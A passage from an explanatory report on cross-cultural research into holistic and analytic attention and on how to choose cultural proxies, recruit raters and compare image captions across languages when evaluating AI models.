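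*Does Language Matter?* (2016) tests this idea by comparing Korean speakers with Chinese speakers. The theory treats both groups as East Asian and therefore holistic, but Chinese usually puts the figure first, as English does. Thirty speakers each of English, Chinese and Korean, living in Britain, China and South Korea, described three pictures online in five or six sentences, then answered questions about the backgrounds from memory.

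| Average score | English speakers | Chinese speakers | Korean speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of background information in the descriptions | 5.10 | 7.70 | 10.97 |
| Correct answers about the backgrounds | 5.90 | 5.73 | 6.33 |

The Chinese speakers wrote more about backgrounds than the English speakers, as the theory predicts. But the gap between the Korean and Chinese speakers was larger than the gap between the Chinese and English speakers, which a single East Asian style does not explain. The Korean speakers wrote about twice as much background information as the English speakers but did not clearly remember more of it, because the small differences in memory were not statistically significant.

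The study followed one from 2012 by Yayoi Tajima and Nigel Duffield, who compared Japanese, Chinese and British participants. The Japanese participants mentioned more of the background than the other two groups, mentioned it first more often, and remembered it better. The Korean speakers in the later study did not remember the background better, but that study used half as many pictures, so its memory test may have been too short to detect a difference.

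Neither study can isolate the effect of grammar. The Korean participants may simply have been more thorough, which the lack of a time limit allowed, and China and South Korea differ in more than word order.

An experiment by Hannah Faye Chua and Nisbett, described by Nisbett and Masuda, suggests that language does not explain the differences between cultures. The researchers randomly assigned Taiwanese students to write in Mandarin or English. The students recounted events from their lives, summarised stories and described silent comedies. In both languages, they focused less on the central character than Americans did and said more about emotions. Random assignment makes the design strong, but the experiment measured how people tell stories, not how much they say about a background. Also, of the East Asian languages in these studies, Chinese has the word order closest to English. Senzaki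 and colleagues cite other studies of bilingual people that found effects of both language and culture.

The question therefore remains open for Japanese and Korean descriptions of pictures. This uncertainty matters here because captions consist entirely of language.

### Tests that need no description

If holistic attention is a general style, it should also appear in tasks without storytelling. A common test uses *compound figures*, such as a large 4 made up of small 8s. A person who identifies the large number faster than the small ones has a "global" preference, which the theory associates with holistic thought. In *embedded figures* tests, people look for a simple shape hidden inside a complex one, which should be easier for analytic thinkers.

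In *Do Easterners and Westerners Differ in Visual Cognition?*, Hakim, Simons and colleagues (2017) repeated three prominent studies with much larger samples than the originals. They *preregistered* the work, recording their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The tasks tested global and local preferences, judgements of absolute or relative length, and change detection. Asian international students and American students, all living in the United States, showed little consistent difference. The Chinese and American students differed on some measures of change detection but not on others.

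Living in America could have reduced the differences for the Asian participants in the later study. But Chua and colleagues' Chinese participants were also studying in America, so anyone who dismisses the later result for that reason has to explain the earlier one.

Čeněk, Tsai and Šašinka (2020), in *Cultural variations in global and local attention and eye-movement patterns*, recruited 69 Czech and 60 Taiwanese students and gave them all two kinds of task. They expected the Taiwanese to be more holistic in both. On the compound figures, both groups identified the large number faster than the small ones, by an average of 0.17 seconds for the Taiwanese and 0.13 for the Czechs. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The Taiwanese students also took about twice as long to answer overall, which makes a comparison in raw seconds less informative.

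The other task used photographs with one or two main objects, which students viewed for four seconds each. With one object, the Czechs fixated on it more often, 8.2 times to 6.8, but the two groups spent about the same total time on it. The Taiwanese students spent longer on the background, 1.22 seconds compared with 0.97. They did not look back and forth between object and background more often than the Czechs, although people with a special interest in relations would be expected to. With two objects, the Czechs moved their eyes from one to the other more often.

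Part of the difference in background time may come from the equipment. The two laboratories used different eye trackers, and the fixations recorded for photographs with one object added up to about 3.2 seconds in Taiwan and 2.9 in Czechia. Participants spent about 38% of this time on the background in Taiwan and 33% in Czechia, which is a smaller relative difference than in the raw times.

Čeněk and colleagues then checked whether students with a stronger global preference also looked more at backgrounds. They found no significant relationship among the 108 people with usable data from both tasks. They interpret the theory as saying that a holistic person is holistic across tasks, so this result is a problem for it. They contrast this view with a model by the psychologist Maria Kozhevnikov and colleagues, in which cognitive styles are flexible adaptations to particular environments and tasks.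 Under that model, someone could easily favour the large number in a compound figure and still concentrate on the main object in a photograph.

Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues (2024) ran the widest test so far, reported in *Investigating the geography of thought across 11 countries*. They preregistered the study and gave three tasks, based on compound and embedded figures, to 993 university students in Armenia, Australia, Brazil, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany, Ghana, the Philippines, Slovakia, Taiwan and Türkiye. They modelled response times in detail instead of only comparing averages.

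The countries differed, but not as the theory predicts. The University of the Philippines' *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026) notes that the Filipino students performed much like the Slovak ones. Lacko and colleagues also found that national individualism, which the theory links only to analytic thinking, was associated with both analytic and holistic thinking. When they sorted participants into profiles, no profile combined a strong preference for one kind of thinking with a weak preference for the other. It is therefore misleading, at least for these tasks, to treat holistic and analytic thinking as opposite ends of one scale.

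Taiwan was the only country in the sample from East Asia in the narrow sense, and neither Japan nor the United States took part. The study is therefore a better test of how widely the theory applies around the world than of the original comparison. A failure on compound figures cannot refute a finding about descriptions of fish, because people do different things in the two tasks. It does, however, weaken the idea of a general style that would let a researcher infer from a description how a whole people thinks.

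### Newer evidence from scenes

Experiments with scenes have continued to find differences between groups, some of them large. For Šašinková, Čeněk and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring cross-cultural variations in visual attention patterns inside and outside national borders*, 242 students put on virtual-reality headsets and looked freely at 28 three-dimensional scenes for four seconds each. Every scene contained two main objects, such as a scooter and a car, in a detailed landscape. The researchers treated eastern and western Turkey as separate groups:

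| Group | Average time on the two main objects, in seconds |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0.69 |
| Ghana | 1.22 |
| Eastern Turkey | 1.33 |
| Czechia | 1.55 |
| Western Turkey | 1.76 |

The Taiwanese participants spent the least time on the objects, which fits the theory well, and nobody had to describe a scene while viewing it. The students from western Turkey spent the most time on the objects, although the researchers had expected the Czechs to do so. The 0.43-second gap within Turkey, which a single Turkish average would have hidden, was statistically significant, while the 0.22-second gap between eastern Turkey and Czechia was not.

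The study was not preregistered, and the groups were unbalanced. Women made up 69% of the Taiwanese group but only 26% of the western Turkish one, and women spent less time on the main objects. But adjusting for gender and several other characteristics did not change the order of the groups, so the results still support a difference between the Taiwanese students and the others.

Earlier research had found that an object can look sharper in a scene where it belongs than in one where it does not. Hussain Ismail, Wibowo and colleagues (2026) compared this effect in White British and Malaysian-Chinese participants. Their paper, *Do Semantically Consistent Scenes Sharpen Perceived Object Representations Across Different Cultures?*, is a *registered report*, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect the data.

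The Malaysian-Chinese participants showed the usual effect, but the White British participants showed none. Context thus mattered more to the group that the theory would call holistic, as the theory predicts. But the theory's explanation failed, because individual differences in holistic and analytic tendencies did not account for the result. Neither did differences in how far people saw themselves as independent of others or connected to them, which many psychologists believe shapes these tendencies. The researchers speculate that the groups may differ in how their brains use expectations to interpret what they see, but they have not tested this.

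### How surroundings can train attention

In the original theory, the causes are social. Nisbett and Masuda argue that people with many obligations to others have to keep an eye on the context, and that this becomes a habit of attention. People who grow up elsewhere should then form different habits, and in several of Nisbett and Masuda's studies Asian Americans gave answers between those of East Asians and European Americans, usually closer to the latter. They also mention interviews with mothers in Beijing over ten years of market reform. At first the mothers mainly hoped that their children would fit in and get along with others, but by the end they wanted them to be ambitious and skilled. If such values shape attention, a claim about how Chinese people see could go out of date within a generation.

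The look of a place may also affect how people attend. Yuri Miyamoto and Nisbett photographed the surroundings of randomly chosen post offices, schools and hotels in three pairs of places: New York and Tokyo, Ann Arbor and Hikone, and the villages of Chelsea (Michigan) and Torahime. They used software to estimate the number of objects in each picture from the edges it detected, and found 32% more objects in the Japanese scenes. Crowding does not seem to be the reason, since Ann Arbor is much more densely populated than Hikone. Nisbett and Masuda suggest that people who attend to many things build busy places, and that people also learn to attend this way from being in such places.

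In the change-detection experiments, both Americans and Japanese noticed changes to objects more easily in scenes that resembled America, and changes to the background more easily in scenes that resembled Japan. Miyamoto, Nisbett and Masuda later found that people were better at detecting background changes after looking at a series of Japanese street scenes than after looking at American ones, whatever their culture.

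Ueda and Komiya tested the same idea with eye tracking. They showed 32 students at Kyoto University either 120 Japanese or 120 American street photographs. The students also rated neutral photographs, such as one of a dog in a park, before and after this series. In the second round, more street photographs were shown between the neutral ones. Students who saw Japanese streets moved their eyes over a wider area than those who saw American streets. When they then saw new neutral photographs with a single object, the group that had seen Japanese streets spread their gaze more widely than before. Their average on the researchers' measure of spread rose from 120 to 148, while the other group's went from 132 to 129.

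The result is only suggestive. The students who saw Japanese streets had started with the lower average, so some of their increase may be a return towards a normal level. With neutral photographs of several objects, the gaze of both groups spread out. All the participants were Japanese, and nobody tested how long the effect lasted. Still, if a few hundred photographs can change how people from one culture look at a dog in a park, a difference between two countries could partly reflect what participants saw shortly before the experiment.

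### From a group to a person

Suppose researchers find a reliable difference between two groups in how much people attend to backgrounds. How much we can infer about any one member depends on how far the groups overlap. Imagine that both groups' scores follow normal curves with the same spread, and that their averages are 0.3 standard deviations apart. A standard deviation measures how much people within a group typically differ from its average.

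The curves cross halfway between the averages, 0.15 standard deviations from each. If Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x standard deviations from its average, the area that the two curves have in common is:

2 × Φ(−0.15) = 2 × 0.440 ≈ 0.88, or 88%

Now pick one person at random from each group. The difference between their scores is 0.3 on average, but it varies more than either score does, because both people vary. Its standard deviation is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The chance that the person from the higher group has the higher score is therefore:

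Φ(0.3 ÷ 1.41) = Φ(0.21) ≈ 0.58, or 58%

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. A large enough study could establish a difference of this size beyond reasonable doubt, but the difference would still be a poor basis for guessing about an individual.

Real differences vary greatly with the task. The table shows the same formulas applied to results that Čeněk and colleagues and Šašinková and colleagues reported for Czech and Taiwanese students. The figures are approximate, particularly in the last row, where the Czech scores varied much more than the Taiwanese scores.

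| Measure | Higher group | Difference in standard deviations | Overlap | Chance that a random member of the higher group scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global preference, compound figures | Taiwanese | 0.29 | 89% | 58% |
| Time on the object, photographs with one object | Taiwanese | 0.20 | 92% | 56% |
| Time on the background, the same photographs | Taiwanese | 0.90 | 65% | 74% |
| Time on the main objects, virtual scenes | Czech | 2.21 | 27% | 94% |

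The differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant, and the second is in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. The difference in the last row is large enough to guess fairly safely which of two students, one from each group, would look longer at a virtual scooter. In Senzaki and colleagues' experiment, the groups differed by about 0.7 standard deviations in how often the first sentence of a description mentioned the background. That would mean an overlap of roughly 73% and a chance of about 69% that a random person from the group with the higher average would outscore a random person from the other, although scores from 0 to 8 fit a normal curve only loosely.

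Even a safe guess about how a person will do on one task does not extend to another. *Cultural differences are not always reducible to individual differences* (Na et al., 2010) used 10 measures of analytic and holistic thinking and another 10 of social orientation, meaning how far people see themselves as connected to others. The cognitive measures distinguished groups as the theory predicts, but someone who was holistic on one measure was not reliably holistic on the others. The social measures also distinguished groups, but their correlations with one another among individuals were negligible.

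Two traits can both differ between countries without being correlated among the people within each country. For example, Dutch people are taller than Americans on average and also cycle more. These differences have unrelated causes, so there is no reason to expect the tallest people in Utrecht to be its keenest cyclists.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose two equally large groups differ by 0.3 standard deviations on each of two tests, and that the tests are unrelated within each group. Each group's average then lies 0.15 from the overall average on both tests. If a researcher pools everyone, the correlation between the tests is:

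0.15² ÷ (1 + 0.15²) = 0.0225 ÷ 1.0225 ≈ 0.02

The groups differ on both tests, but a person's score on one barely predicts her score on the other. Na and colleagues conclude that a construct can validly distinguish groups without validly measuring individuals. A defender of the theory can accept this and still use "holistic" to describe a pattern across many people, but the word then no longer refers to something in each person's mind.

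Suppose the manager who chose Ms Mori to watch his security monitors had read about the fish experiment and given her the recognition test, and she had turned out to be unusually sensitive to backgrounds. He would still have had little reason to expect her to notice a man climbing over a fence on one of the screens.

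## Choosing what stands for a culture in an evaluation

Šašinková and colleagues had to decide whether to treat Turkey as one group or two. An evaluator of image descriptions faces the same kind of choice, but a harder one, because a model has no nationality. The evaluator must decide what will count as Turkish, Japanese or Mexican in the study. This could be the language of the prompt, the place in the photograph, the people who judge the captions, or some combination.

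### The usual proxies

*CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of work on the cultural abilities of language technology, found that 72.8% of papers used language as their main proxy for culture, 22.2% used a country or region, and 5% used something else. Researchers choose language largely because it is convenient. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that every question a model receives is in some language, but users often don't mention their country, beliefs or circumstances.

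| Proxy | What it captures | What it misses | When it is defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Shared laws, schools and media | Regions, minorities, migrants and social class | The question is about a country, and the sample covers its main regions and groups |
| Language | Grammar, vocabulary and habits of writing | Differences between countries that share the language | The claim is only about captions in that language |
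| Place where someone took the photograph | Local buildings, clothes, food and landscape | How people from the place would describe it | The question is whether a model recognises things found there |
| Annotator's self-description | Groups the person identifies with | Identities missing from the form, and how much each one matters to her | The form allows several answers, and the claim stays close to the people recruited |

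The place where a photograph was taken is easy to misuse as a stand-in for culture. A Canadian tourist's picture of a Kyoto hotel lobby can fairly test whether a model recognises a Japanese hotel, but it doesn't show how Japanese people look at hotels. Self-description lets people choose their own labels, but usually from a list that somebody else wrote. That list may leave out the identities that matter most to them, such as the regional ones that Baumann found in Southall.

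Combining proxies for a culture helps. *CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,000 questions about images from 30 countries in 31 languages, and pairing country with language lets researchers compare countries that share a language. Country is still a coarse proxy, and *CuBEs* (2026), a set of tests that relies on it, acknowledges that a single baseline for a region can hide differences of class, gender, religion and ethnicity. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) recommends treating proxies as "partial windows" on a culture, which seems about right.

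### One language, several countries

In Spain a *tortilla* is usually an omelette, and in Mexico it is a flatbread. A caption that calls a potato omelette "una tortilla" is correct in Madrid but could mislead a blind reader in Mexico City about what is on the plate. A study that treats Spanish speakers as one culture has no good way to score that caption.

Some evidence suggests that models partly separate Spanish-speaking countries. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), researchers searched a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for neurons associated with each of seven Spanish-speaking countries, then switched off one country's neurons at a time. Switching off Chile's neurons changed 12.0% of the model's answers about Chile, and switching off Uruguay's changed 11.4% of its answers about Uruguay. But switching off one country's neurons often also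 changed 7.5% to 12% of the answers about another country. The researchers suggest that the model combines features common to the Spanish-speaking world with cues specific to one country, such as its landscapes.

English is no better as a proxy for a culture. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which annotators from the United States, Britain, Australia, Singapore and South Africa disagreed significantly about what counts as hate speech.

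Changing the prompt language also does not reliably make a model answer like people from a particular country. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) tested an AI system called JEV on questions about values. Asking the questions in Arabic did not by itself move JEV's answers towards the Saudi pattern. When the researchers also gave JEV a Saudi or American persona, asking the questions in Arabic weakened the contrast between the two countries by 29.5 points, while describing the persona in Arabic weakened it by only 3.9. Because they used only one translation, they could not tell whether Arabic or that particular translation was responsible.

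Researchers can check any label by comparing the differences within the group it names with the differences between that group and others. If annotators in Mexico and Spain disagree about captions as often as annotators in Mexico and the United States do, "Spanish speakers" is the wrong label for the group.

### Separating language from culture

With people, researchers can test the same person in two languages. In *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004) gave students sets of three words, such as *monkey*, *panda* and *bananas*, and asked which two were most closely related. Students could pair the monkey with the panda by category, because both are animals, or with the bananas by relation, because monkeys eat bananas. The theory of holistic and analytic thought predicts that Chinese participants will favour relations and Americans will favour categories.

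In the first study, 43 European American students took the test in English. The researchers randomly assigned 250 bilingual Chinese students, 131 at the University of Michigan and 119 in Beijing, to take it in either English or Chinese. A student's score was the number of relational pairs minus the number of category pairs across 10 sets.

The European Americans clearly preferred categories. The Chinese students at Michigan were more relational than the Americans even when they took the test in English, so the language of the test cannot explain that difference. But language still affected some of the Chinese students:

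| Average score | Tested in Chinese | Tested in English |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland students in Beijing | 3.24 | 1.63 |
| Mainland students in the United States | 4.64 | −0.50 |
| Hong Kong students in the United States | 1.31 | 0.50 |
| Singapore students in the United States | 1.38 | −0.38 |

(The paper also gives the −0.50 figure as −0.73.) The differences between languages were statistically significant for mainland students, but not for those from Hong Kong or Singapore. Ji and her co-authors attribute this to how people learn English. In Hong Kong and Singapore, children start learning it young and mix the two languages in daily life. On the mainland and in Taiwan, they learn it later, mostly in classrooms, so each language may bring to mind a different set of habits.

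The evidence for this explanation varies by place. The researchers analysed the 20 Taiwanese students together with the mainland students at Michigan, and the combined group was more relational in Chinese. But most of the Taiwanese students had taken the test in English, so too few took it in Chinese for a meaningful comparison within that group. For Singapore, the gap between languages was 1.76 points, slightly larger than the 1.61 in Beijing. The Singapore gap was not statistically significant, but with only 21 students, that is weak evidence that language made no difference.

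The Hong Kong result is more solid. In a second study, 59 students in Hong Kong and 57 in Beijing took one version of the test in each language, about two weeks apart. The test language affected the Beijing students but not the Hong Kong students, and this difference between the cities was statistically significant.

The usual practice of testing everyone in their native language can therefore make a cultural difference look larger. Ji and colleagues add that testing in English might instead hide part of a real difference, so it is unclear which figure is right. They also regret that they could not find enough Americans who read and wrote Chinese, so it is unknown whether Americans would have become more relational in Chinese.

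An evaluator can apply this design to a model by requesting captions of the same photographs in Spanish and in English, in each language once for a reader in Mexico and once for a reader in Spain. Comparing the four sets would separate the effect of the prompt language on the model from the effect of naming a country, though it would not measure either effect on people.

### Whether to measure culture in parts

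Some critics think better proxies would not solve the problem. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 *benchmarks* (standard tests for comparing AI models) from the viewpoint of anthropology, which treats culture as something people practise, dispute and change. They faulted six for treating countries as cultures, including SeaExam, which puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. They also faulted most of the 20 for letting a few annotators represent a whole group, and some for taking the majority's answer as correct.

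They chose the benchmarks by hand and left out tests with images, so their counts don't measure how common these faults are in work on captions. Despite their criticism, they would keep nationality as one layer among several, alongside local and diaspora communities, and have social scientists help lead a project from the start.

Oh and colleagues object to treating culture as trivia, such as test questions about which dish belongs to which country. They argue that apparently neutral tests contain cultural assumptions too. For example, a Korean email to a superior often begins with a remark about the season or the weather, so a scoring rule that rewards getting straight to the point would penalise it. A caption guideline that puts the main object first also contains a cultural assumption.

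A third group of researchers wants "thick" evaluation. The term goes back to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a thick description of a wink explains what it means instead of mentioning only a closing eyelid. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, applied the idea to AI-generated images through workshops in South Asia. Participants cared whether a picture of Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower was accurate, but they also noticed what was missing, whether a sari belonged to the right region, and what a picture implied. Some Pakistani participants objected that nearly every man in the pictures had a beard, which was plausible in any one picture but suggested a Western stereotype across all of them.

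*CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) turns thick evaluation into an automated test for language models. A model answers yes or no about whether some behaviour is acceptable and explains its answer in two to four sentences. GPT-5 then scores the explanation. The ten models tested scored only 0.39 to 0.58 out of 1 on referring to the relevant subgroup, such as an ethnic or religious minority.

Vo and Koyejo conclude that yes-or-no tests overestimate cultural competence, but their results are mixed. On a measure that gives each type of answer equal weight, models averaged 0.74 when they had to explain their answers and 0.67 when they did not. The explanations are still useful because they reveal weaknesses that a bare "yes" hides. But the test compares them with reference material that researchers prepared in advance, so it omits the open discussion that made the South Asian workshops informative.

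*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, by Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google (2026), defends measurement and deliberately avoids the long dispute over what culture is. It divides culture into what people produce, what they do, and what they know and value, then into topics such as cuisine and smaller facets such as particular foods. Some measures check facts, while others rely on human judgements of whether a response is appropriate, which the paper says require a varied group of raters. The advantage of this approach is that a poor result identifies something to fix. A developer can do more with the finding that a model confuses South Indian breakfast dishes than with the finding that it lacks cultural understanding.

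The approaches would lead to different work on, for example, captions of breakfasts in India:

| Approach | What the evaluator would do |
|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Work with anthropologists and local people to find out which regional, religious and class differences matter, and record disputes about them |
| Oh and colleagues | Check what kind of reader the instructions and scoring rules assume, then revise them with actual readers |
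| Vo and Koyejo | Have the model explain its description, and score whether the explanation fits the particular region or community |
| Dev and colleagues | List dishes by region, count how many the model identifies, and ask varied raters whether the captions are appropriate |

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Rida Qadri, who led the South Asian workshops, also co-wrote the Google framework, which explicitly calls for "thick evaluation". The strongest opposition comes from humanities scholars. In *Computational Hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that culture is a variable to measure, because conflicting interpretations of the same thing can all be valid.

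That argument is persuasive for questions of meaning, but not for questions of fact, such as whether a plate holds *idli*, a steamed rice cake, or *paratha*, a flatbread. Counting a model's mistakes is the right way to study those. Whether "a humble village breakfast" is a charming or a condescending description depends on the reader, so a list of dishes doesn't help. An evaluator can count the mistakes and ask people about the phrase, but shouldn't combine the results into one score for "Indian culture". Dev and colleagues themselves warn that users may trust such scores too much, and that rewarding a model for following dominant norms can reinforce oppressive ones.

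### Whom to recruit, and how many

The right number of people to consult depends on their role in the evaluation. A small group can identify problems that outsiders would miss. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) consulted 10 blind and low-vision people in Britain, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala for *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*. Qadri and colleagues had 11 participants from Sri Lanka, 11 from Pakistan and 15 from India. Neither team treated its participants as a representative sample. Johnson's team describes its participants as experts in their own experience.

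Estimating how common something is takes far more people. In the invented umbrella study, 60 of 100 Japanese participants and 45 of 100 Americans began with the street. Even if both samples were random, the 95% margin of error on that 15-point gap would be:

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.137, or about 14 points

The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 29 points. With 10 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 43 points, too wide to tell which group was more likely to begin with the street.

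Asking a few people to rate many captions doesn't solve this, because a strict rater is strict about all of them. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item on one dataset of safety ratings rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis took account of each rater's behaviour across items.

Researchers also need to decide which differences within a group the sample should cover. Qadri's team asked local partners instead of using the same list in every country. Religion mattered in all three countries, but Muslims are a minority in Sri Lanka and the majority in Pakistan. Age can matter as much as region. One Indian participant said their mother and grandmother used to cover their heads, but that village women no longer do. A panel of students might not know the older custom, while grandparents might think it is still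 current.

Johnson's team recruited by state because few people in Tamil Nadu would know the Chundan Vallam, a racing boat from Kerala. But the researchers recruited through their own networks and interviewed only in English, which excluded residents who don't speak it. A study of captions in Malayalam, Kerala's main language, would need interviews in Malayalam.

Asking a model to play the participants is a poor substitute for asking real people. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, changing a persona's age altered JEV's answers about as much as changing its nationality, and changing its gender moved them in stereotyped directions. An evaluator who used such personas to check captions for stereotypes could approve stereotyped captions because the personas' own answers are stereotyped.

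### What participants should decide

Many evaluations bring in people from a culture only at the end, to score outputs against criteria researchers have already written. Both workshop teams involved them earlier. Qadri's participants wrote the image prompts, and the researchers deliberately left "good representation" undefined. Each person judged images alone before the group discussion, so that a confident speaker could not decide everyone's opinion.

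Johnson and colleagues asked participants whether each image would be suitable to show the public, and then what features a suitable image must have. For comparison, they had GPT-4o write its own criteria. Its list for a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille, included a display for visual feedback, which is inaccessible to blind users.

The researchers then used GPT-4o as a judge model to apply the participants' criteria. Its decisions matched a human annotator's on 78% to 88% of images, depending on the object, but it often accepted images it should have rejected. The annotator found none of the 50 pictures of the Chundan Vallam acceptable, while GPT-4o accepted 17%. Good criteria from a community therefore don't make an automatic judge reliable, and a person still has to check a sample of its decisions.

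In a study of image descriptions, participants could choose some of the photographs, say what a description of each should mention, and object to how the researchers have defined the groups. The researchers would still decide how to sample and analyse the data. They should decide what participants can change before recruiting anyone, because consulting participants is hardly worthwhile if the criteria are already fixed.

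### Keeping disagreements in the results

If 20 people in Mexico rate a caption from 1 to 5, an average of 3 could mean that all 20 gave it a 3, or that ten gave it a 1 and ten gave it a 5. A report needs to show how many people gave each rating so that readers can tell indifference from disagreement. It should also include the raters' reasons, and break the ratings down by region or age if the researchers planned to do so and recruited enough people.

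Averages are even less reliable across countries. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. Averages of 3.4 in Japan and 4.1 in the United States might therefore reflect the same opinions. Asking people to choose between two captions avoids some of this problem because they can't choose a midpoint.

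Leaving disputed questions out of an evaluation isn't neutral. Johnson's participants disagreed about 33% of the workshop images. Some accepted a guide cane with red reflective tape and others did not, so the researchers left red tape out of their criteria. They acknowledge that such choices depend on values. This one favoured the people who accepted the tape, because an image could now pass with or without it. Keeping the criterion and reporting a separate result for each view would have shown the disagreement.

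Some disagreements also show that the evaluator has asked the wrong question. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant defended pictures of women in traditional clothes because many women dress that way. Another replied that every picture showed the same thing, and that one in four could show a woman from "a modern society". Both could be right, because each picture may be fair even if the set is too narrow. If participants had voted on each picture separately, the evaluator would have recorded a disagreement about clothes and missed the complaint about the set.

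## Comparing image descriptions across languages

Workshops with a few dozen people can show what matters to them in a picture, but not how often captions in their language mention it. To find that out, researchers count what appears in large collections of captions. Most of the evidence about people comes from two such collections.

### The captions that researchers compare

*Crossmodal-3600* (Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues, 2022) presents 3,600 photographs with human captions in 36 languages. For each language, the researchers looked for 100 photographs from places where people speak it. They mostly succeeded, but they chose the "Hindi" photographs from anywhere in the world because they had already assigned those from the region to Bengali and Telugu.

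The writers were native or fluent speakers who could also read English, and they all followed the same English instructions. Each writer first rated a model's English captions for a batch of 15 photographs, then saw the photographs again without captions and described them in the target language. The team hoped to teach everyone a common style without giving them a text to translate. A common style makes the captions easier to compare, but reading the same kind of English just before writing may also have weakened the differences between languages.

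Two people writing in the same language can still disagree about what a photograph shows. Given a photograph of racing cars at the Porsche Museum in Stuttgart, one Romanian writer described a classic grey convertible with similar cars parked behind it, and the other described toy cars on a white shelf.

The second collection covers only English and Japanese, but it is much larger. COCO, a widely used set of photographs, has about five English captions for each picture. For *STAIR Captions* (Yoshikawa, Shigeto and Takeuchi, 2017), about 2,100 people wrote 820,310 Japanese captions for the same photographs, again five for each. They did not refer to the English captions, but their instructions differed from those given to the people who wrote the English ones.

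### Do several languages cover more than one?

To compare mixed-language and single-language sets, Ye and colleagues used the Crossmodal captions in English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They counted the objects, attributes and relations in the translated captions. For example, "a woman under a red umbrella" contains two objects (woman and umbrella), one attribute (red) and one relation (under). Pooling it with "a woman on a wet street" gives three objects, two attributes and two relations, because the woman counts only once.

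Captions pooled across three languages contained 4.35 objects on average, 46.0% more than the 2.98 in captions pooled from one language. They also contained 66.1% more relations and 66.8% more attributes.

The paper illustrates the 46.0% with a mixture of English, French and Chinese, but its main table shows that the figure is an average over many mixtures. This mixture contained 3.71 objects, 43% more than English alone. English had the fewest objects of the seven languages, so almost any mixture compares well with it. The mixture contained 31% more objects than the average for its three languages, which was 2.83.

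The number of captions is also a problem. A mixture of three languages needs three captions, but Crossmodal has exactly two English captions and at most two Japanese captions for each photograph. Ye and colleagues don't explain how they handled this. If they compared three captions in different languages with two in the same language, some of the extra objects came from the extra caption.

Two other results from Ye and colleagues avoid this problem, and both show smaller gains. When they generated three captions per language with each of two models, LLaVA and a Google captioning service, mixing languages added 21.9% more objects on average. They also asked 10 English speakers in the United States and 10 Japanese speakers in Japan to describe 30 photographs. Adding Japanese captions to English ones produced 8.4% more objects than adding further English captions did. This is the fairest comparison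 of human captions in the paper. Combining two languages would probably add fewer objects than combining three in any case, so the 8.4% doesn't refute the 46.0%.

Three captions from Google's model in English, French and Chinese mentioned 23.9% more objects than three captions in English. The researchers counted only objects on an existing list of what each picture contained, so the increase did not come just from using different words for the same things.

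Ye and colleagues report that descriptions in any two languages share only 63.1% of their objects on average. They relate this figure to what human writers find salient, but it seems to come from descriptions by Google's model, because the totals in the table behind it match those for the model, not those for people.

A test by Ye and colleagues suggests that a single caption reveals very little about its writer's language, even though there may be real differences between languages. They trained a simple classifier to guess the original language of translated captions, and it was right 16.43% of the time, compared with 14.29% by chance. They ran the test to show that translation had left no obvious traces. By contrast, Tao and colleagues' classifier almost always identified the model that wrote a caption, though the two tests used different methods.

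Patterns emerge over many captions. Ye and colleagues trained separate copies of a captioning model, each on human captions written in one language and translated into English. For six of the seven languages, the copy trained on that language did best on new captions from it. For Chinese, the copy trained on French captions did slightly better. The copies had therefore learned some difference between the sets of captions, but it could have been the habits of a few writers.

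### When people and models give opposite answers

Ye and colleagues' counts for English and Japanese show why a model's captions are poor evidence about speakers:

| Average number per pooled set | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, people's captions | 2.59 | 3.41 |
| Objects, Google's model | 3.65 | 3.13 |
| Relations, people's captions | 1.54 | 1.99 |
| Relations, Google's model | 2.96 | 2.37 |
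| Attributes, people's captions | 1.27 | 2.47 |
| Attributes, Google's model | 1.67 | 1.59 |

The Japanese writers named 32% more objects than the English writers, but captions from Google's model included 17% more objects in English than in Japanese. A researcher who used the model to study speakers would have got the direction of the difference wrong. A newer model's captions might match people's, but a researcher could discover that only by collecting captions from people. Ye and colleagues left out LLaVA's Japanese and Korean captions because they were too poor.

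The figures for human-written descriptions don't fit the theory of holistic and analytic attention neatly either. The Japanese sets contained 29% more relations than the English ones, as the theory predicts, but also 94% more attributes, which the theory links to analytic thought. The same data could therefore be used to argue that Japanese writers are analytic.

Changing the language a model writes in can also have about as much effect on its captions as changing the model. Captions from one model in three languages covered 92.4% as many objects as English captions from three different models.

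### Which things captions mention

The number of objects in a caption doesn't show what they are. Berger and Ponti's measure, saliency, is more informative. If an image i has n captions in language l, the saliency of a thing o is:

saliency(l, o, i) = [f(o, c₁) + f(o, c₂) + … + f(o, cₙ)] ÷ n

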